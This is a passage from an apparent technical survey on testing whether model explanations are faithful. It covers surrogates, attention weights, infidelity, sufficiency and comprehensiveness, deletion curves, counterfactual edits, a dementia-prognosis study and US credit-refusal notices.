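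The ripple is artificial, but ordinary training can also produce models with similar outputs and different slopes. In another simulation, McCormick generated data with 20 input variables. The second variable, x₂, was a copy of the first with a little noise, and several others also followed the first. The target depended strongly on x₁ and only weakly on x₂, with a slope of 0.1. McCormick trained 22 models on the same data (ten neural networks, eight random forests and four gradient-boosted tree models) and varied only the random seed within each type. Their mean squared errors on test data all fell between about 0.003 and 0.005, close to the 0.0025 minimum set by noise in the target. The slopes still varied considerably between models, especially among the tree models. Part of this variation is an artefact, because a tree's output changes in steps and has no useful slope at a step. The models'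 predictions also diverged markedly when McCormick moved x₂ from −3 to 3 and held the other variables fixed. That experiment doesn't depend on slopes, and it takes the models well outside their data, in which x₂ is nearly always close to x₁.

### Surrogates that match a model and use other features

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) considers explanations that omit a feature people would object to a model using. It proves that, because features can be correlated, an explanation can match a model on every input in the data distribution and still mislead people about whether to trust the model. For example, if the remaining features carry enough information to reconstruct race, an explanation that omits race can reproduce the decisions of a model that uses it.

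They then ran a study about bail decisions with experts in law and criminal justice. The model used race and gender to classify defendants as risky or not. The explanation left both out and included features the experts expected, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation instead of the model's own rules. A ratio like this can be large because very few people trusted the model when they saw its rules, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

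A surrogate whose outputs perfectly match the model's would give an auditor the correct rate of "risky" labels for each racial group. But it can't show whether the model uses race to produce those rates, which is a separate question, often in law as well.

Several researchers have proposed comparing the reasons as well as the outputs. DFKI's catalogue calls these measures internal fidelity. One method applies the same attribution technique to the model and the surrogate, then counts how many top-ranked features they share. Another compares counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have received a different output. For a refused applicant with "no" on both inputs, changing postcode to "yes" would reverse the decision of the lender's model, while changing income to "yes" would reverse that of the income rule.

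Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, turned the attribution version into a measure called ShapGAP. It calculates SHAP scores for the model and the surrogate on each input, takes the distance between the two lists of scores, and averages over the data:

$$\text{ShapGAP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\big(S_f(x_i),S_g(x_i)\big)$$

The distance d can be Euclidean, which depends on the size of the scores, or cosine, which compares only their relative pattern. Cosine distance is 0 for lists in the same proportions and 1 for orthogonal lists.

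Mariotti and colleagues tested ShapGAP on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 records and a German credit dataset with 1,000, using logistic regressions and small decision trees as surrogates. On both datasets the logistic regression matched the model's predictions more often than the trees did, but its ShapGAP was much larger, so the two measures would have led to different choices of surrogate. The model for the credit data was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so it is not surprising that a tree's scores resembled the forest's more closely than the logistic regression's did.

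ShapGAP compares one SHAP explanation with another, so it inherits the weaknesses of SHAP. To score a feature, SHAP estimates what the model would output without it, which requires filling in a value for the missing feature. In the lending example, if the fill-in values ignore the applicant's other input, an approved applicant with "yes" on both inputs gets a postcode score of 0.5 and an income score of 0 under the model, and the reverse under the income rule. Over the whole file, the Euclidean ShapGAP is 0.71 and the cosine version is 1. But if the fill-in values follow the pattern in the file, where the two inputs usually match, the model's scores for the same applicant are 0.275 for postcode and 0.225 for income, and the rule's are again the reverse. The Euclidean ShapGAP then falls to 0.10 and the cosine version to 0.04, because the correlation between the inputs hides the difference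 between the explanations, as it did the difference between the outputs.

### Language models that give the same answers

Researchers often study open language models, whose weights anyone can download, because they cannot look inside commercial ones. They hope their findings apply to both. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, tested whether two models that give similar answers also respond similarly when part of the input is missing. The study compared eleven models: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen, two from GPT and one from Gemini. It left out the GPT-5 and Claude families because those services do not report the probabilities the method needs.

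The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage to answer it from. For each question, the researchers recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". A large positive number means the model is confident that the answer is "true". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, 27,516 deletions in all, and recorded how far the log-odds moved. This gives each sentence a score, called its attribution.

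They computed r², the squared correlation, between every pair of models, once for the predicted log-odds and once for the effects of the deletions. This measure is more forgiving than the R² used to score surrogates because it ignores any constant offset or difference in scale between two models. The median over the 55 pairs was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for deletion effects, and predictions agreed more closely than effects in every pair. Two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama reached 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for effects, while the weakest pairs scored below 0.1 on both. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median for effects to 0.168, but the median for predictions stayed at about 0.72.

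The researchers checked whether random variation could explain the gap. Hosted models can give slightly different numbers on repeated runs, which limits how well any two of them can agree. The researchers ran each model five more times and correlated its deletion effects across runs. The correlations were 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1. Their product, 0.913, is the highest r² expected between the two models, and it was the lowest such ceiling for any pair. Dividing each pair's score by its ceiling raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455. The researchers also estimated a floor by shuffling one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models had given the same answers. This left an r² of 0.175, mostly because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. With only passage sentences, the floor was 0.017 and the observed median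 was 0.404.

The comparison between predictions and effects changes when the questions are divided by their correct answer:

| Questions included | Median r², predictions | Median r², deletion effects | Pairs (of 55) with closer predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
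| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

Two competent models both give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones. The gap between these clusters produces a high r² even if the models' degrees of confidence within each cluster are only weakly related. A deletion effect is a difference between two log-odds from the same question, so the gap cancels out. As Chlenski and colleagues conclude, the pooled figure of 0.718 mostly measures agreement on the answer. The last two rows need some caution because they keep only questions on which both models favor the same answer, and r² tends to fall when scores vary less.

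These results show that models do not always agree more on outputs than on the reasons for them. In the first three rows, agreement on deletion effects stays between 0.43 and 0.45, while prediction agreement varies around that range. An analyst who knew only that two models had a prediction r² of 0.72 could not have inferred their agreement on deletion effects. However, pairs that agreed more on predictions also tended to agree more on deletion effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs.

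Chlenski and colleagues also looked for questions on which an open model's explanation could stand in for a closed model's. They used Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate for GPT-4o and picked the third of questions on which Qwen's answer depended most heavily on one passage sentence. On those questions, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. On the other questions, the two models agreed 47% of the time. Choosing questions by Qwen's confidence did not help. Qwen answered "true" to most of the selected questions, and a single sentence often states the answer to questions of that kind.

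Qwen, the open surrogate, was least informative about the closed models' mistakes. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, their top sentences matched 40–49% of the time, even on the favourable questions. When both gave the same wrong answer, their top sentences matched 66–80% of the time. Someone using an open model to investigate a closed model's error should therefore first check that both make the same error.

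None of these models was trained to imitate another, so the study provides only partial evidence about surrogates that were trained to do so. Its test also depends on deleting sentences from passages, which can produce odd inputs.

### The dispute over attention weights

The same question about outputs and reasons caused a well-known argument about attention in 2019. Many networks that process text have an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and combines the words according to those weights. The weights add up to 1 and are easy to display as a heat map, so researchers often presented them as explanations.

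*Attention is not Explanation*, by Jain and Wallace, challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with two other ways of scoring words, one based on gradients and the other on deleting words one at a time. They then replaced the attention weights in trained networks, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. Because the networks often gave nearly the same output with very different weights, they argued that no single set of weights could faithfully explain a prediction.

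Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement weights. A trained network calculates its attention weights from the text, using parts trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parts and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. The average film review in the data had 179 words, and a network that reduces a review to one number can reach that number with many different sets of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

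Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests. In one, they forced the network to weight every word equally. This barely changed its performance on two news datasets. On one of them, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both datasets from the later tests, since attention can't explain much in a network that doesn't need it. In another test, they trained a complete second model, called an adversary, to make similar predictions to the original with attention weights as different as possible. They found such models, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

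They then gave each set of weights to a much simpler network that processes every word separately, to see whether the weights carried useful information about which words matter:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original trained network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
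| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on all four tasks. The adversary's weights were much worse than the original weights on three tasks but equally good for anaemia. So the original weights seem to reflect something about the words, but this does not prove that the original network's output depended on the words with the highest weights.

Jacovi and Goldberg also use the Model Assumption to reject explanations. They derive from it that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, and they note that adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's can supply such counterexamples. But this corollary depends on the doubtful half of the assumption, that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. If a second lender used a model based on income, its decisions would match the first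 lender's on 950 of the 1,000 applicants. A method that answered "postcode" for the first model and "income" for the second would be correct both times. Matching outputs therefore do not confirm an explanation, and an alternative that fits the same outputs does not refute it.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a 2019 test of attention by Serrano and Smith, who deleted words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Rankings that combined attention with gradients identified the important words better than attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which covers predicting which laws apply to a legal case, treats attention as a partial explanation and tests it by removing the sentences with the most attention.

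Chlenski and colleagues' data suggest that attention is a weak guide in newer language models too. Average attention weights were very similar across their five open models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's deletion effects (median r² of 0.002). Attention weights can't be negative, so they were unlikely to show whether a sentence pushed the answer towards "true" or "false". When the researchers looked only at the size of the effect, average attention explained about 12–14% of the variation among passage sentences.

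## Testing an explanation by changing the inputs

When Serrano and Smith deleted words to test attention, they used one version of a general procedure for measuring faithfulness under interventions:

1. Work out what the explanation implies will happen to the output if part of the input changes.
2. Make that change and keep the rest of the input the same.
3. Run the model on both versions and record the difference between the outputs.
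4. Score how well the prediction matches the difference, then combine the scores over many changes.

The 2,000 flips that the income rule got wrong were trials of this kind.

Many tests remove a feature, but most models need a value for every input, so the experimenter has to choose a substitute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual ones: zero, the population average, a value drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Some substitutes produce inputs that the model would never normally receive. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes any test that changes the inputs by three choices: which changed inputs to use, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. It proves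 that three of the best-known tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so users need to know which claim each test examines.

### Infidelity: the size of an effect

An attribution gives numbers, and one can read them as predictions of how far the output will move. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, score these predictions with a measure called infidelity:

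$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\varphi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The vector I contains the amount subtracted from each feature, and φ contains the attribution's scores. Multiplying each amount by its score and adding the results gives I⊤φ, the predicted fall in the output. The actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). The measure averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual falls over many random choices of I, so 0 is the best possible result.

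An applicant has two inputs, both equal to 1, and the decision is 1 for "approve" or 0 for "refuse". Each trial flips a fair coin to choose one input and removes it by setting it to 0.

| Input removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by (postcode 0, income 1) | Squared error | Fall predicted by (postcode 1, income 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
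| Average | | | **1** | | **0** |

The income attribution is worse than one that gives both inputs a score of 0, which would have an infidelity of 0.5.

These numbers depend on which inputs each trial removes. If each input is removed or kept by a separate coin flip, some trials remove both and some remove neither. The income attribution is right for those trials, so its infidelity falls to 0.5. If every trial removes both inputs, the trials test only the sum of the scores, so the income attribution has an infidelity of 0, as does any other pair of scores that adds up to 1.

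Yeh and colleagues proved that several popular attribution methods minimise infidelity for a particular kind of change. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the slope of the output. For the removal pattern built into SHAP, the best attribution multiplied by the inputs gives SHAP's scores. A method therefore has an advantage when the test uses the changes it was designed for. On images of handwritten digits, with random squares of pixels removed, infidelity was 2.38 for a slope-based method, 1.20 for SHAP and 0.46 for a method that Yeh and colleagues had optimised for removing squares. When they used SHAP's removal pattern instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

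They also checked whether low infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people then saw explanations from four methods and guessed which half each model used.

| Explanation method | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output | 0.55 | 47% |
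| Slope, averaged over noisy copies | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients (slopes averaged along a path from a blank input) | 0.35 | 53% |
| Attribution with the lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Each method received 32 guesses, so the first three rows differ by one correct answer each and are no better than chance. The last method did much better, but its infidelity test removed either the left or the right half of the picture, which was the distinction people had to make. The experiment shows that an explanation fitted to the right intervention can be very useful, but it provides little evidence that a moderate improvement in infidelity helps.

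For some models, every attribution has an infidelity above zero. Suppose a second lender approves anyone with "yes" on either input. For an applicant with "yes" on both, removing one input changes nothing, but removing both causes a refusal. If a separate coin flip decides whether to remove each input, the best attribution gives each input a score of 1/3 and has an infidelity of 1/12. It can't reach zero because adding separate scores cannot represent a rule where either input is enough.

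### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness: enough and needed

A rationale has no scores, so it cannot predict the size of a change. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, test two other claims: that the named features are enough for the model to reach its output, and that the model needs them. Let f(x) be the probability the model gives to its original answer, and let R be the rationale:

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus R)$$

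Sufficiency is the fall in probability when the model receives only the rationale, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the model receives everything except the rationale, so a high score is good. These are the scores for an applicant with "yes" on both inputs under three different lenders:

| Lender approves if | Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
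| Postcode is "yes" | Postcode | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode is "yes" | Income | 0 | 1 |
| Postcode is "yes" | Postcode and income | 1 | 0 |
| Either is "yes" | Postcode | 0 | 0 |
| Both are "yes" | Postcode | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, postcode is enough for approval but not necessary, because income is also enough. In the last row, postcode is necessary but not enough. The rationale in the third row gets perfect scores even though it includes income, which the model ignores, so neither test penalises irrelevant features.

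DeYoung and colleagues applied these tests to attributions by taking the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as rationales and averaging the results. They compared three ways of scoring words against random scores. The datasets below cover film reviews, checking claims against source texts (FEVER), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). C stands for comprehensiveness and S for sufficiency.

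| Source of the scores | Reviews, C | Reviews, S | FEVER, C | FEVER, S | e-SNLI, C | e-SNLI, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Slope of the output | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The random row is needed to interpret the others. A comprehensiveness of 0.105, for example, is only slightly higher than the 0.081 that random words score on the same data. On FEVER, attention was practically no better than chance. LIME did best in every column, which is partly to be expected because it computes its scores by dropping words and recording the model's response.

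Another approach is to build sufficiency into the model by having one network pick out a snippet of the text and giving a second network only that snippet. DeYoung and colleagues treat such rationales as faithful by construction and don't apply the two tests to them. The guarantee covers only the second network, since we can't tell from the snippet why the first network chose it.

### Deletion and insertion curves: the order of importance

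*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses two tests of whether an attribution ranks features correctly. The deletion test removes an image's pixels from most to least important and plots the model's probability for its original answer as they are removed. If the ranking is good, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

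For the lending applicant with "yes" on both inputs, deleting postcode first gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0, and deleting income first gives 1, 1 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas under the curves of 0.25 and 0.75, respectively. In the insertion test, the areas are 0.75 for postcode first and 0.25 for income first. Both tests depend only on the order of the inputs, so an attribution of (postcode 0.6, income 0.4) gets the same scores as the correct attribution (postcode 1, income 0).

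Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often infer what is behind a small blurred patch. They started insertion from a blurred image because restoring pixels to a blank canvas can create misleading shapes, such as an oval that the model classifies as a balloon.

The same idea appears in an earlier paper, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which removes image regions from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measures the area between the two output curves. A good heat-map gives a large area, because the output should fall quickly when the most relevant regions are removed first and barely change initially when the least relevant are. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends the deletion and insertion tests to models that output a number rather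 than a category.

The insertion and deletion tests can rank the same methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, had the best insertion score on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It scored 0.50, against 0.28 for another method, DeepLIFT. On deletion, where lower is better, DeepLIFT beat RISE, scoring 0.014 against 0.044.

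### Counterfactual edits: replacing a feature

A counterfactual edit rewrites a text to change one concept, such as changing a candidate's experience in a CV from two years to ten. The effect of the edit is the model's output on the new text minus its output on the old one, and a faithful explanation should predict that effect. Removing words from the CV can leave broken sentences, and it doesn't show whether the model would have rated the candidate differently with ten years' experience.

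The hard part is getting the second text. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes two options. A person can rewrite the original and try to keep everything else constant, or a researcher can search for an existing text that expresses the same concepts except the one of interest. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, uses edits written by people to measure the true effects. The best explanation method it compared was a naive baseline that estimated these effects by sampling existing texts.

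Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate the texts in *LIBERTy* themselves, so they don't need human editors. They specify a causal model of how concepts such as gender and work experience influence one another, and a language model turns each set of values into a document, such as a CV. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update every concept that depends on it, and generate the document again with the same template, writer persona and random factors. The effects are therefore exact for these texts, but the texts are synthetic.

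They score explanations in two ways. Error distance measures how far the explanation's scores are from the measured effects. Order-faithfulness checks only whether the explanation ranks two edits correctly. Suppose extra experience raises the probability of "qualified" by 0.30 and a change of gender raises it by 0.02. An explanation that scores them 8 and 5 ranks them correctly, even though its numbers aren't probabilities. Order-faithfulness can therefore compare methods whose scores are on different scales.

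Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models and three tasks: detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. Matching methods performed best overall. They estimate a concept's effect by finding similar texts that differ in that concept, using the internal representations of a model trained on the same dataset. All the methods left substantial room for improvement.

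Because the edits also update dependent concepts, their measured effects differ from those of flipping a single input. Suppose the lender's model never uses income, but people who earn more tend to move to the postcodes it favours. An edit that raises income would sometimes change the postcode too, so the model would approve more applicants. An explanation that gave income a positive score would predict this correctly, but it would mislead an applicant who gets a raise and doesn't move.

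### Falsely named features and missed features

A false positive is a feature that the explanation names even though changing it would not affect the output. A false negative is a feature that affects the output but is missing from the explanation. In the income rule, income is a false positive and postcode is a false negative.

Changing the named features one at a time can find false positives. It would expose the padded rationale in the sufficiency table, which passed both tests. Removing or changing the features that the explanation leaves out, as sufficiency does, can find false negatives. But if the lender approves on either input, sufficiency will not reveal that a postcode rationale omits income, because postcode alone secures approval. Comprehensiveness does reveal it, since the model still approves after the postcode is removed. Changing one feature at a time can also be misleading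 for this lender, because when an applicant has "yes" on both inputs, neither change alone affects the output and both features look irrelevant.

The two errors have different consequences. A false positive wastes the effort of a refused applicant who acts on an explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast this applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The scientist can use knowledge of the field to weed out false positives, but a false negative could hide a discovery.

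United States law also requires a creditor that refuses a loan to send the consumer a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues write that the regulations and the purposes of the underlying law require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. If the notice for the lender's model listed income, it would contain a false positive and leave out the only reason for the refusal.

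### Faithful explanations of bad models

The formulas in this section compare the explanation with the model and don't use the correct answer, so the postcode attribution has an infidelity of 0 whether or not postcode helps predict who repays. A faithful explanation of a bad model describes the model's flaws, and people often want one for that reason. A developer who is trying to fix an error, for example, needs to know what caused it.

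Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an image of a car on a road, where a classifier may recognise the car partly from the road. A common way to grade a heat-map is to check whether its highest-scoring point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the car. A heat-map that correctly highlighted the road would fail that check but do well on the deletion test. In another of their examples, a classifier mistakenly identifies a cow in a photo of sheep, and the heat-map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. This explanation is useful because it shows where the mistake comes from.

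Toker and colleagues specified the real effect of each concept when they generated the data, so they could also compare models with those effects. Models trained on the data could track them. Some general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic concepts such as race, possibly because their developers had trained them not to. A faithful explanation of GPT-4o should therefore give such concepts low scores, even where they influenced the correct answer in the data.

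### A clinical test with missing data

Changing the inputs can also test an explanation when some of the data are missing, as is common in medicine. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) trained models to predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The main analysis used 307 people with complete records. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly data sources (MRI scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal-fluid tests and a genetic test), recorded the predictions and explanations, and then restored the hidden data to see what changed.

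Four of the five ways of handling the gaps replaced the missing data with a stand-in, such as the average value in the training set, and the fifth dropped the missing source. In every case, the attribution method still gave credit to missing data. This "phantom attribution" made up 12% to 23% of total attribution on average, and 28% to 45% when all four sources were missing. Adding a flag that marked data as missing produced the lowest figures. In one analysis, filling gaps with averages appeared to eliminate phantom attribution, but only because the attribution method used the same averages as its point of comparison. The figure was 18% when the method used real records instead.

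In phantom attribution, the score may describe the model correctly, because the model may well respond to the stand-in it receives. The harm comes when a doctor reads the score as evidence about the patient.

Language models then turned the scores into short reports for doctors. Some reports stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction, and Kamalov checked these statements by restoring the data. A prediction counted as changed if it moved by at least 10 percentage points. Restoring the PET scan changed the prediction in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model handled missing data, and restoring the genetic test changed it in 3% to 10%. The table shows how often the statements were correct.

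| Instructions to the language model | Three open Qwen2.5 models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report from the scores | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Also told which data are missing | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fill in a fixed template | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Template, with failed claims sent back for revision | 69.4% | 99.9% |

Across all four sets of instructions, the Qwen models wrote that a test would change the prediction in 71% of their statements, but it did so in only 26% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 erred in the other direction. When a restored test did change the prediction, Sonnet had written that the test would make no difference in 5% to 26% of cases, depending on the test. Always writing "no change" would have been correct for about 74% of the Qwen models' statements and 83% of Sonnet's, so even 81.5% accuracy is unimpressive.

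Some reports described a PET scan as unlikely to matter because its score was small. But that score was for the stand-in, and the real scan could have a very different value.

The last row needs the most care because a program compared each statement with the result of restoring the data and sent the false ones back, with the reason, for up to three rounds of revision. The 99.9% shows that Sonnet fixed its statements when told they were wrong, but not that it could have worked out the answers from the scores. This check could not be run in a clinic, where the missing scan does not exist yet.

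## What a passed intervention test leaves open

Before relying on an explanation that has passed an intervention test, a reader still needs to know whether another reasonable test would give the same result, whether the model had learned to handle the changed inputs, and what the experimenter substituted for any removed input. These tests compare the explanation only with the model, so a scientist using the model to learn about a disease can't tell from them whether the explanation is true of the disease.

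### Tests that disagree

When an applicant has "yes" on both inputs and the lender approves on either one, the rationale "postcode" gets the best sufficiency score and the worst comprehensiveness score. If the lender requires "yes" on both, the scores are reversed. Both tests are working properly, because sufficiency measures whether an input is enough for approval, comprehensiveness measures whether it is necessary, and an input can be one without the other.

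Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests can also rank two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four inputs that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing input 1 lowers the output by 12, and removing input 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Inputs 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 1, while inputs 2 and 3 give 7, inputs 3 and 4 give 6, and inputs 1 and 4 give 5. The table compares three attributions.

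| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one test. Infidelity here removes one input at a time, so the attribution that lists the drop in output from each of the four removals gets a perfect score. It scores worst on sufficiency because inputs 1 and 2 have almost no effect without the other two. The model isn't especially strange, since adding an input never lowers its output.

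Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in terms of their three choices (comparisons, assessment rule and aggregation) and sort them by the claim that each one examines:

| Claim about the model | Check | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The scores predict or track changes in the output | Compare the scores of altered inputs with the actual change | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The output depends on the named inputs | Remove or disturb them and look for a large change | Comprehensiveness, removing image regions in order of relevance |
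| The named inputs support the output without the rest | Keep them, or disturb the others, and look for a small change | Sufficiency, insertion |

Changing one of the three choices can change the result. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of inputs with baseline values and correlates the fall in output with the sum of each group's attribution scores. Suppose an attribution for the lender's postcode model scores postcode 10 and income 0. If the test removes one input at a time, the correlation is 1, because the input with the higher score also causes the larger fall in output. Infidelity, the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, is 40.5, because the attribution predicts a fall of 10 for postcode and the actual fall is 1.

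Researchers might disagree about faithfulness because they have different ideas of it, because they have made one loose idea precise in different ways, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second reason explains the disagreement among the eight tests they studied. All eight evaluate an explanation using the model's outputs, so the researchers seem to share a basic idea of faithfulness. Each test also computes its defined quantity exactly, which rules out measurement error as the main cause. Even a single rationale can be made precise in different ways, since "postcode" can mean that the model needs the postcode or that the postcode is enough.

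On this view, people should ask what an explanation will be used for instead of looking for the one correct test. That is persuasive for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test different claims. But a company that is free to choose the claim can choose one that its explanations satisfy, so Shanklin and colleagues want users to report and justify their choices. They leave open whether the choice of what replaces a removed input is part of the claim or part of how it is measured.

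### Credit-refusal notices

US credit law is unusually detailed about how creditors must explain a refusal. Regulation B implements the duty to state the principal reasons. Under its official interpretation, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau clarified in 2022 that this applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official interpretation did not change.

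The rules do not require a particular method for choosing which factors to name, and a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the official interpretation, a creditor can, for example, name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues use these rules to examine a procedure by Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a US bank that later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model approves. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's and records how much each switch raises the log-odds of default. The effect of a switch can depend on which factors have already changed,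 so the procedure averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The notice names the factors with the largest averages, which are called Shapley values.

The law and its purposes help settle which reference to use. A notice explains why an application failed when others passed, and it should show applicants where they fell short. Both favour a reference near the pass mark, as in the regulation's first example. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. With that reference, an applicant with ordinary savings might learn that savings were a principal reason for failing, although people with no more savings had narrowly passed.

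Factors that act together are harder to treat. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be switched. Credit history adds nothing in the half of the orders where it switches before utilisation and 4 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 2. Utilisation also has a value of 2. A notice listing the two factors with the highest Shapley values would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the factors on the notice. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant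 no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies if at least one of the two factors is present:

| When the penalty of 4 applies | Shapley value of each factor | Fall in log-odds after correcting one |
|---|---|---|
| Only when both are present | 2 | 4 |
| When at least one is present | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, although correcting one factor would have very different results for the applicant in each. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone distinguishes the rows, but it would leave both factors off the notice in the second row, where they jointly cause the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law requires the true principal reasons but doesn't determine how to rank joint causes. A bank that uses the Shapley ranking must therefore explain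 why dividing joint effects among the factors should decide what applicants are told.

### Removing inputs and retraining

Even when everyone agrees on the claim, the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model has seen. Its output on a photograph with most of the pixels replaced may reflect the photograph's unfamiliarity more than the importance of those pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labels 76.68% of their ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed mainly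 because it had never learned to use them in that form.

Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to score every pixel in the training and test images.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, at several levels from 10% to 90%.
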